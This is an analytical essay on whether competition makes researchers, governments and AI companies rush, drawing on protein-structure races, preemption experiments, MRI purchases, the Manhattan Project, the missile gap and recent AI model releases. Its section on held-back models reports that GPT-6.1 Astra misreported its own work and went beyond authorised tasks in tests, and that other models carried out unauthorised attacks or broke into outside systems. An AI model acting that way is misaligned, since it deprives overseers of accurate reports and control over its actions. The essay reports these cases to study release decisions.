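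Only some failures of AI safeguards can be fixed later. A developer that releases a model with a weak filter against misuse can often strengthen the filter afterward, but it can't take back weights that a thief has copied, and nobody can undo a disaster.

AI developers may also bear a much smaller share of the harm from rushing than scientists do. A scientist who deposits a poor structure gets less credit for it, though drug designers who need a precise structure lose too. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of a resolution that drug designers are said to need. With a rushed AI model, most of the harm could fall on people who never used it. That gives the developer less reason to wait, so the protein evidence could understate how far AI developers would rush. However, a developer that harms outsiders might face a lawsuit or a government investigation, which a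 scientist doesn't face over a poor structure.

Larger stakes don't guarantee more care either. In this field, scientists did the least careful work on the most important proteins, because those proteins attracted more teams. This effect would be weaker in frontier AI, since few companies can afford to enter however large the prize, but a few close rivals are enough to produce preemption.

Hill and Stein expect their results to hold in other fields where researchers agree on which projects are valuable and lose a lot by coming second, and where quality depends on steady work rather than lucky breakthroughs. AI developers broadly agree that a more capable model is valuable. Testing and security need steady work, so haste should damage them in much the same way. But if making a model safe requires a scientific breakthrough that nobody has made, a few extra months might not help.

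Structural biologists once had a custom that helped them avoid this race. If a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left the structure for that team to solve. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. A similar custom might be harder to establish in AI, since a developer that held back while a rival finished a powerful model could lose far more than credit for a paper.

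### What second place costs, and what scientists think it costs

The penalty for coming second in structural biology is smaller than many scientists fear. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public. Both teams had finished their work, so later differences between them came mostly from who was first. Which team won was hard to predict from the teams' reputations and experience, which makes it less likely that the winners were simply better scientists.

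The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winning paper, or 44% of their combined citations. It was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-10 journal. Most models of scientific races assume the loser gets nothing.

Hill and Stein also asked 822 authors of papers on protein structures to imagine competing with another team.

| | What scientists expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
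| Chance of being beaten between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after being beaten | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations from coming second | 59% | 21% |

"They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), the magazine of his university's business school. Some respondents may have been thinking of teams that were beaten earlier and gave up, which the study's main sample leaves out. But scientists were still too pessimistic when Hill and Stein repeated the comparison with the cases closest to the one they had described to respondents.

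Scientists on losing teams also received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and those early in their careers received 34% fewer. A young scientist may therefore have good reason to rush even if she overestimates the damage to the losing paper.

To see how much mistaken beliefs can matter, suppose a scientist who works on a project for m years achieves 1 − e^(−m) of its potential quality. There is a 50% chance that a rival has the same idea. If there is a rival, they are equally likely to have started at any time from a year before her to a year after. The discount rate is 10% a year. If both scientists hold the same beliefs, Hill and Stein's model gives the following results.

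| Belief about the race | Years of work | Share of potential quality |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.4 | 91% |
| Possible rival, and coming second costs 21% | 2.0 | 87% |
| Possible rival, and coming second costs 59% | 1.5 | 79% |

Here, more than half of the haste comes from overestimating the penalty. Scientists who also overestimate the chance that they have a rival have even less reason to rush. If the true chance were a ninth of what they believed, the same ratio as in the survey's figures for being beaten before publication, they should work for 2.3 years, almost as long as if they had no rival.

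Accurate information could slow this kind of race without any agreement between the rivals. In the example, each scientist would gain by working longer once she knew the true penalty, even if her rival kept rushing. Reducing the penalty could also help. Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have promised not to judge a paper less favorably because another team published first.

AI developers, too, might exaggerate the penalty for being second. Amodei thought that Anthropic had probably lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos, but a lost lead is not the same as lost revenue, and nobody appears to have measured how much revenue a developer loses through such a delay. The protein figures can't settle the question, because an AI developer may use its newest model to build a better one, whereas a structural biologist can't automatically use one structure to win the next race.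 The true penalty in AI could therefore be much larger than 21%, and a developer that fears a large penalty may be right.

Reputation also affects the penalty. A well-known laboratory received 65% of the two papers' citations when it beat an obscure one, and still received 54% when it lost. If the same is true of AI companies, the best-known developers lose less by coming second than newcomers do.

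### Giving up the value of waiting in a laboratory

Deadlines and funding can make scientists rush, as can rivals. In a laboratory, experimenters can hold deadlines and funding constant and change only the number of competitors. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) studied an investment whose value rises and falls at random. The first investor to take it receives its value minus a cost that only that investor knows, and the others receive nothing.

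Suppose each of three investors has a cost between $50 million and $80 million, with every amount equally likely. The interest rate is 4%, and the investment's value has no trend and a volatility of 20% a year. With no rivals, an investor with a cost of $50 million would wait until the investment was worth $100 million. With two rivals, the same investor should invest at about $58 million. Competition therefore cuts the investor's margin by about five sixths, from $50 million to about $8 million.

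If volatility rises to 30%, waiting becomes more valuable. The lone investor holds out for about $138 million, but the investor with two rivals still invests at about $59 million, because that investor has to worry mainly about the rivals' costs, which haven't changed.

The 2008 working-paper version of *Preemption Games* describes an experiment in which 72 people played 600 rounds in randomly matched groups of three. As the theory predicts, players invested at lower values in these groups than when they had the opportunity to themselves. Changes in how the value moved significantly affected when lone players invested, but not when competing players did. In the published article, Anderson and colleagues write that competition "drastically lowers" the value at which players invest, and that the investor with the lowest cost usually moved first.

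These players followed the theory more closely than volunteers did in most of the experiments on research spending, who often kept investing when they should have given up. Choosing when to take a prize may be easier than choosing how much to spend in every round of a long race.

Competing players hardly responded when waiting became more valuable, which is worrying for AI. A lone developer that learned of a promising new safeguard might well postpone a release until it was ready, while one with close rivals might change its date very little. It is also worrying that the player with the lowest cost usually went first. If careful preparation is a large part of the cost of a launch, the developer that prepares least could launch first.

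But the second player in this game gets nothing, which makes it an extreme case. Second place is worth something in AI, as it was in structural biology, and the launch example suggests that even a moderate second prize lets rivals wait much longer. The players also risked only small sums of their own money and couldn't hurt anyone else. The experiment is good evidence that people understand the logic of undercutting, but we can't use it to estimate how many months early an AI developer would move.

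### Why did hospitals buy MRI scanners when they did?

Competition can lead firms to move earlier even if none of them fears that a rival will move first. A hospital that buys a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner attracts patients from other hospitals. Economists call this gain *business stealing*, and it is a reason to buy early even if the other hospitals have already fixed their own purchase dates. Preemption means buying even earlier in order to buy before a rival does.

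Suppose the two companies in the earlier adoption example are hospitals, and the laggard earns $9 million a year. We can see the difference by comparing their adoption dates with the dates a single owner of both would choose.

| Who decides, and how | First purchase (years) | Second purchase (years) |
|---|---|---|
| One owner of both hospitals | 5.0 | Never |
| Separate hospitals that fix their dates in advance | 4.6 | 6.0 |
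| Separate hospitals that can react to each other | 3.1 | 6.0 |

Business stealing moves the first purchase forward by about five months and is the only reason for the second, which reduces the hospitals' combined profit. Preemption then moves the first purchase forward by another year and a half.

Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, estimated the effects of business stealing and preemption among American hospitals. He inferred what a scanner earned and cost from differences in when hospitals bought one, how many competitors they had and how much demand there was. He then calculated what would have happened without each effect. Competition substantially changed both the purchase dates and the hospitals' profits, but he attributes most of the change to business stealing and a smaller part to preemption.

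The split depends on his model, since nobody can observe the same hospitals without their competitors. It is still a good reason not to treat every early purchase, or every early AI release, as evidence of preemption. Qi's model of AI releases, for instance, compares competing companies with a lone one, so the nine tenths of early release that Qi attributes to the rival could include both effects.

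The distinction also affects what would slow AI developers down. If they mostly fear preemption, it might be enough for each to commit to a release date that the others can verify. If they mostly want to win each other's customers, each would commit to a date that was still too early, so they would need a common rule or a smaller reward for releasing first. Hospitals are a reasonable comparison for selling AI models, since customers can move to whichever company has the better product, but a poor one for a race in which the winner could shut everyone else out, because a hospital that buys its scanner second can still treat patients.

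## What do weapons programmes show about racing an unseen rival?

A government building a secret weapon, unlike a hospital checking whether its neighbour has bought a scanner, has to guess what its rival is doing, and the rival may not be racing at all. In a preemption model, this makes no difference at first, because a player decides when to move based on what it believes about the rival. A false belief that the rival is racing speeds the player up as much as a true one. If the player then learns that the rival has dropped out, it should slow to the pace it would choose alone.

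Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that the United States twice raced an opponent that had decided not to compete, first Germany over the atomic bomb in the 1940s and then the Soviet Union over long-range missiles in the late 1950s. He relies mainly on a history by Richard Rhodes and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear plans.

### Racing Germany to the bomb

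In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms can split and release energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would use this to build a weapon, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both exiles from Nazi Germany, wrote a memorandum urging the government to start work quickly. They argued that the only effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat of another.

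The physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had little evidence of what Germany was doing. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Frisch's later explanation that the idea for the bomb was "reasonably obvious", so some German scientists had very probably had it too. The German war office had in fact begun a secret nuclear project in the spring of 1939. Frisch was right to suspect German work on a bomb, but he couldn't know how far it would go.

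| Date | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | War office starts a secret project in spring | Small committee starts work in October |
| October 1941 | Research continues | Roosevelt approves a larger programme |
| April 1942 | Experimental reactor produces more neutrons than it absorbs | Still three months from the same result |
| June 1942 | Leaders decide against a bomb programme | Planning continues |
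| September 1942 | Reactor research continues | Project gets a new head and top priority |
| May 1945 | Surrenders | Work continues |
| July 1945 | | Tests the first bomb |

The large American bomb project came from a more hopeful view of its prospects as well as from fear of Germany, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Despite that fear, the first committee was slow and poorly funded, and the country spent only about $15 million in three years. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible, but the head of the American committee filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had replied, and he and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then persuaded Washington to act. The report had made the project look far cheaper than it turned out to be, estimating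 $20 million for a plant, less than a fortieth of what the American plants eventually cost.

Germany gave up on the bomb just as the Americans were about to spend heavily on theirs. Belfield lists three reasons. The physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg, its leading nuclear physicist, could not promise that the reaction would stay under control. The third probably mattered least. According to Speer, Hitler disliked the idea of setting the earth on fire but also joked about it, and thought it lay far in the future. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also attributes the German decision largely to logistics.

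The American programme spent about 99% of its $1.83 billion after September 1942. Its rival had stopped trying to build a bomb three months before that. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of US GDP.

### Why didn't the Allies find out?

Ord finds it surprising that Britain and the United States spied so little on the German nuclear project before the Normandy landings of June 1944. They cared enough about it to sabotage the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water. But Germany needed heavy water for its reactor experiments whether or not it was building a bomb. Its physicists were still trying to get a reactor working in early 1945, so much of what an outsider could have seen would have been consistent with either a bomb programme or reactor research alone.

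A government can be right to start a race and still regret it. Suppose a crash programme costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100 if the rival is racing too. The government should start if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the rival is racing. At 20% it should start, though four times out of five it will find that the rival was not racing. Finding out first would save it 8 on average, so it should be willing to pay a lot for good intelligence.

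Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what the scientists knew. Germany had started early, and it had the industry for such a project, since it spent more on V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the bomb. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to begin. His criticism applies more strongly to the years after 1942, when accurate news from Germany could have changed the scientists' minds. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

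However, it might have been disastrous if Germany had learned about the American project. Ord thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its own project if it had known in 1942 how seriously the Americans were taking the bomb. The Allies would therefore have gained from learning about Germany's project only if Germany had not also learned about theirs.

A smaller project from the same period fits the theory better. The Americans got their first reactor working in December 1942 and began to worry that Germany had done so years earlier and was storing radioactive material to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 some of the leading scientists had started theoretical work on a similar weapon of their own, and had worked out which substances would be easiest to make and most harmful to the body. Germany never got a reactor working, so the project had started from a false belief. It ended when further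 analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try such an attack, but by then only a few people had done some calculations.

### Going on after Germany had gone

The main project was much harder to stop. After the Normandy landings, the United States sent agents ahead of its troops to learn how far Germany had got. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, already doubted that Germany could be ahead, because he had seen how long the work was taking the Americans. In the autumn of 1944, a British colleague told him that there was no German bomb programme to deter. He resigned, the only scientist to do so for that reason. Belfield quotes Ellsberg as saying that officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why.

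Secrecy can't fully explain why the others stayed. A reader replying to Belfield's essay pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos also had access to the information behind Rotblat's decision. They certainly knew in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, two months before the bomb's first test.

By then the project had other purposes. American leaders hoped the bomb would force Japan to surrender without an invasion, which might kill far more people. Ord adds that some wanted to end the war before the Soviet Union could claim a share in the occupation of Japan, and to show the Soviets America's new power. These goals gave the project a deadline, because the bomb had to be ready before the war ended to be useful against Japan. So the Americans had reason to hurry even without a close rival.

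The low remaining cost also favoured finishing the bomb. The project spent 51% of its money in 1944 alone, and its workforce peaked in June of that year. By the time Rotblat left, most of the money had been spent, so the government could get a working bomb for much less than the original price. Finishing the project could therefore make sense even if the government might never have started it for use against Japan.

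James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, gave a worse argument for dropping the bomb. According to Szilard, he said Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. That money was gone either way. Ord calls the argument a sunk cost fallacy, vanity or, at best, a way of winning votes by bombing civilians.

The American project also helped create a real rival. Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because the names of well-known physicists had begun to disappear from the journals. The Soviet Union expanded its own programme in 1942, after learning of the work in other countries, and again after Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible. Soviet spies also obtained thousands of pages of detail, which historians often estimate brought the first Soviet bomb forward by one to two years, to 1949.

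### Could the test have ignited the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, physicists meeting at Berkeley discussed whether the atomic bomb they were planning might destroy the world by accident. Edward Teller pointed out that it would create temperatures never before seen on earth. Nitrogen nuclei in the air might then fuse and release enough heat to make their neighbours fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. The hydrogen in the oceans might do the same.

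Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, later recalled his reaction to the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run a chance" of ending humanity. If he remembered correctly, avoiding that catastrophe mattered more to him than winning the race, even when he thought Germany might be ahead. He never had to act on that view, and stopping the American project would not have removed the danger, since a German test could also have ignited the atmosphere.

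The physicists checked at once and calculated that the fire could not spread, because the air would always lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions heated it. The danger had seemed possible only because Teller had made very pessimistic assumptions. In 1946, Teller and other physicists at Los Alamos set out the argument in more detail. They found that energy losses would exceed gains even if nitrogen reacted far more readily than expected, though they still thought further work was desirable.

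Accounts differ on how worried physicists still were about igniting the atmosphere by the time of the test on July 16, 1945. Inside Science reports that they already knew it could not happen when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the test. Stafford and colleagues write that physicists remained worried until the test. Both may be partly right. James Conant, a senior administrator who watched the explosion, had heard the joke a few minutes earlier. The flash was so long and bright that he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

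Stafford and colleagues also present fear of a German bomb as part of the reason for taking the risk. That fear helps explain why the project existed, but it can't explain the decision to test, because Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier. Most of the physicists seem to have gone ahead because they trusted the calculation, so their decision doesn't show whether they would have accepted a substantial risk to win.

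Rivalry probably did more to weaken the checking. The project was secret, so no outside scientist could review the calculation, and the scientists who did it wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a second team to repeat the analysis, or appointed people to argue against going ahead. He doubts that the physicists could be 99% sure they had made no serious mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. It released three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react.

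### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. It launched the satellite Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither Report, written by expert advisers to the American government, claimed that the United States was falling behind, and people began to speak of a "missile gap".

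American fears peaked in the summer of 1958. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959 with an all-out effort, and thousands later in the decade. With several hundred, it might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to strike back. Belfield takes these missile estimates from Ellsberg, who was then at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force.

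In 1961 American intelligence counted four Soviet missiles, about a tenth of the American number, and all four were at one site. The Soviet Union could have built missiles quickly, as the experts had said, but it had not done so. This undermined Ellsberg's assumption that the Soviet leaders were bent on conquest, because they had passed up what he thought was their only chance to gain the ability to disarm the United States.

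American intelligence had made the same kind of mistake a few years earlier. Between 1954 and 1957 it estimated that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, hundreds of long-range bombers. Belfield reports that the Soviet Union had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and only ever built 93, while the United States expanded its own bomber fleet to more than 2,500.

Belfield thinks that fear of the missile gap brought the American build-up forward by about five years. His estimate assumes that, without this fear, the Americans would have waited until the Soviet Union began its own build-up. That seems to credit them with too much restraint. They first tried to launch an ICBM in June 1957, two months before the Soviet Union succeeded in launching one and five months before the Gaither Report, so fear of the missile gap can't have started the programme. It may have made the programme larger and faster.

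Secrecy can't account for most of the buildup either, because most of it came in the years after 1961. Belfield points out that the government classified the new estimate above Top Secret, which helped the myth of a missile gap persist. But in October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, signalled in a speech that the Americans knew there was no gap.

Politics may be a better explanation for the supposed missile gap. The Army and Navy disputed the Air Force's figures in the 1950s, and the Air Force had the most to gain from a large missile programme. John F. Kennedy used the gap to attack the Republicans, and historians still don't know how far he believed in it. Belfield himself suggests, in a reply to readers, that military services and their suppliers have an incentive to exaggerate threats because it helps them get funding.

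### Would the programmes have gone ahead anyway?

Few people doubt that somebody would eventually have built both weapons, but they disagree about how much later. Belfield suggests that the bomb might have come a decade later, because governments would have struggled to justify such spending in peacetime. He speculates that international control would then have been easier, because Stalin died in 1953. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* estimates a delay of several years, after which several countries would probably have built the bomb at about the same time. That could have been either more dangerous or less dangerous than an American monopoly.

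The history of nuclear weapons can't settle this question, because the other countries that built the bomb did not work independently. The Soviet Union copied from the Americans, British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and everyone after 1945 knew that a bomb would work.

Two cases also can't show how often countries race against a rival that isn't racing. Belfield chose these two because the fears turned out to be wrong, and when a reader raised this problem, he agreed that they don't establish a general pattern. He meant them as a warning. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) likewise accepts that not all such sprints are mistaken. Governments also underestimate their rivals. Some American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one four years after Hiroshima.

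The cases are even harder to apply to companies. An AI developer can see its rivals' products, so it is unlikely to race for years against a company that has left the field. It could still misjudge an unreleased model or a foreign government's project. The Manhattan Project also took place during a world war, when leaders accepted costs and dangers that a company's investors might not.

Germany and the Soviet Union never told the Americans that they had held back, so neither case shows what happens when a rival stops openly. The United States did stop openly when President Nixon announced in November 1969 that it was ending its biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 but assumed that the Americans would cheat. It went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly to keep up with the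 Americans.

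## Have AI companies released models early because of rivals?

AI companies can see each other's products on release day, and their executives often comment on them in public, so it is easier to learn what prompted an AI release than what prompted the first long-range missiles. But a company that worried about a rival didn't necessarily release anything early. To know whether it did, we need the date it would have chosen without the rival, and companies rarely publish their plans.

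Many of the best-known cases are also not strictly preemption, because the company was hurrying to win back customers or prepare for the next round after its rival had launched.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and did not release it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had used the model for safety research instead and was wary of speeding up progress by showing what its models could do. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, after concluding that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

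Anthropic gave up a chance to release a chatbot before OpenAI did, citing concern about a race between AI developers. The sacrifice probably looked smaller then than it does now, since nobody knew in mid-2022 how many people would want a chatbot. Holding Claude back didn't stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT, and after that, keeping Claude private would have done much less to slow anyone down.

Google also had unreleased chatbot technology, LaMDA, when ChatGPT appeared. The company declared a "code red" in response, according to Artificial Ignorance's *OpenAI's Code Red*. On February 6, 2023, Google announced a chatbot called Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Google's advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a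 day. Bard opened to the public in March.

The Bloomberg article *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reported that staff who tested Bard before its launch had called it a "pathological liar", and that a senior manager had overruled a risk assessment that found it wasn't ready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority. Given the timing and the staff accounts, Google very likely released Bard sooner because of ChatGPT, but how much sooner is unclear because it had not previously announced a release date for a chatbot.

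### OpenAI's answers to DeepSeek and Google

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned step by step and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best model at a much lower price. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and promised to "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence because Altman linked the timing of OpenAI's releases to a rival.

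OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31. This was on schedule, since Altman had announced in December that it would come out around the end of January. OpenAI may have moved other products forward. Without the December announcement, though, we would probably have mistaken o3-mini for an early release, given the dates and Altman's promise to move releases forward.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in response. According to Artificial Ignorance, CEO Sam Altman ordered staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, with daily calls and temporary transfers between teams. To speed up that work, OpenAI reportedly delayed advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse.

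OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. A few days earlier, The Verge had reported that OpenAI had planned the release for later in the month but moved it up because of Google. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week, and that the company had been working on the model for many months.

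Both accounts can be true. No company can train and test a frontier model from scratch in the 23 days between the two releases, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.2 before Gemini 3 Pro came out. It could still have cut the last stage short. If The Verge was right about OpenAI's planned release date, competition from Google brought the release forward by about three weeks at most.

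| Release | Rival's earlier launch | Days between them | Reported plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard announced, February 6, 2023 | ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 | 68 | None |
| o3-mini, January 31, 2025 | R1, January 20, 2025 | 11 | Around the end of January |
| GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 23 | Later in December |

### Less time for testing

Releasing a model a few weeks early may matter a great deal if the time is taken from safety testing, which usually happens near the end of development. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers now had only days to examine new models, and that some had less than a week with o3. People who knew about the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing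 more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI's reply is reasonable but incomplete. An automated test can do in an hour what once took a person a week, and the structural-genomics groups were faster than other laboratories without doing worse work. But automation helps less with dangers that nobody has yet written a test for, and an outside expert who has a model for six days has little time to find them.

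The best evidence of preemption concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) reported that executives wanted to launch before the conference to draw attention away from Google. The safety team had nine days for its tests and no time to double-check its work. The Washington Post had earlier reported that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

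In this case, OpenAI launched before its rival because of that rival, and had less time for testing as a result. But the accounts come from unnamed employees, some of whom may have been unhappy with the company for other reasons. OpenAI also stood to gain only a day or two of publicity by hurrying a safety test, which suggests either that it valued attention highly or that its managers saw little danger in the model.

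Some models are released with no known safety tests. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, the publication Transformer found no mention of such tests in the documentation, though DeepSeek may have done some and kept the results private. V3.2 has open weights, so anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek skipped tests because of a rival. A company might skip them simply because they cost money and no law requires them.

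### Models that companies held back

Companies sometimes delay a finished model even when competitors are close, so fear of rivals does not always decide when they release. According to Artificial Ignorance, Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems, only after delays for safety evaluations. This was during OpenAI's code red. Google had just overtaken OpenAI on several tests, so it may have felt able to delay, as the race models predict for a leader.

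In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted its most powerful features for finding and attacking weaknesses in computer systems. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without human help.

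OpenAI could restrict one set of features and still sell the model for other work, giving up only part of the revenue. Theoretical race models in which a developer either launches or waits leave out this option. Partial restriction should reduce the revenue a company loses by holding back, at least for dangers it can separate from the rest of the product.

OpenAI then withheld a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 and use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. It confirmed the decision on September 28, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without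 checking back.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised.

OpenAI had close rivals at the time, so the decision is good evidence against the idea that competition forces a company to release whatever it has. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a large loss to protect outsiders. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work, so the flaw would also have hurt OpenAI's sales. The company could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and it launched another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at about the same time. It was also under scrutiny because its experimental models had broken into other organisations' systems, and it had just paused training of its most capable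 models.

The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed was not absolute. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

AI companies probably also hold back models more often than the public knows. An employee who thinks a launch was rushed may tell a reporter, but a company that postpones a model by a month has little reason to announce it. The public record therefore makes them look hastier than they are, although it's hard to guess by how much.

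### Google's return to the frontier

Google released no new flagship model for almost a year after Gemini 3 Pro. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, but the company dropped the model, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Google "took a little bit of a step back" and worked on its faster, less powerful Flash models.

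When Google was behind, it skipped a generation at the frontier and sold cheaper AI models in the meantime. It then returned to the frontier with several releases in quick succession. Skipping a generation in this way is possible in theoretical models where companies invest in steps.

| Model | Limited access or announcement | Wider release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 | October 13 |
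| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | November 10 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | | November 18 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | | November |

Most of these dates come from Google. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first model as "rolling out soon", and the model opened to developers, businesses and consumers 13 days later. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) later announced the wider releases of those two models. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) adds Hydrogen, a faster model for everyday work. The date of Carbon's limited preview comes from Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026).

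The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* and CNA both describe the launch as an attempt to regain ground from OpenAI and Anthropic. Kavukcuoglu gave The Information a different reason for hurrying, which BolNews' *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap* quotes. He said Google wanted to release "an early post-training output" (post-training is the work that follows pretraining, including RL) as soon as possible "because we see the results and we are excited". The wish to release before rivals do could well lead a company to put out an early version, but so could ordinary impatience, since even a company without rivals earns nothing from a model it hasn't released.

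The price is more informative. CNA reports that Google charged developers $2 per million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to Argon and $10 per million it produced, and that both prices would double after November 30. A company with no rivals would have less reason to sell its best model at half price for seven weeks. The discount suggests that Google wanted to take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't show that Google feared another company would launch first.

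OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also offers a rough test. If Google had been racing to beat Astra to market, it could have slowed down once OpenAI cancelled the model. Google released Argon widely 15 days after the cancellation and Carbon four weeks after that, with no sign of slowing. This is only weak evidence against preemption, because Google was trying to catch up with models already on sale and still had Anthropic to worry about.

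Google first gave Argon and Carbon to vetted cybersecurity experts instead of putting them on sale right away. In BolNews' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Kavukcuoglu says that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", and Google planned to use the experts' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards. On the day of Argon's wider release, Google published a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent tests of whether Argon helps with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation.

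Argon and Carbon both went from limited to wider access in 13 days. That short period limited how much Google could have learned from the experts and fixed before everyone else got access, though much of Google's own testing could have taken place before the limited release.

All of these releases came after the heads of the leading companies publicly agreed in September that the race should slow. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* says the first week of October "did not look like a pause". But Amodei had asked for capabilities to improve more slowly, and a company can release models it has already trained while it slows work on the next ones, so release dates are a poor guide to whether the companies kept their word.

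### Why so many releases fall close together

On November 10, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 hours before Google widened access to Carbon, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and Google announced Argon, all within a few days, according to Schenck's (2026) *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. The companies may have been responding to one another, but the dates alone don't show it.

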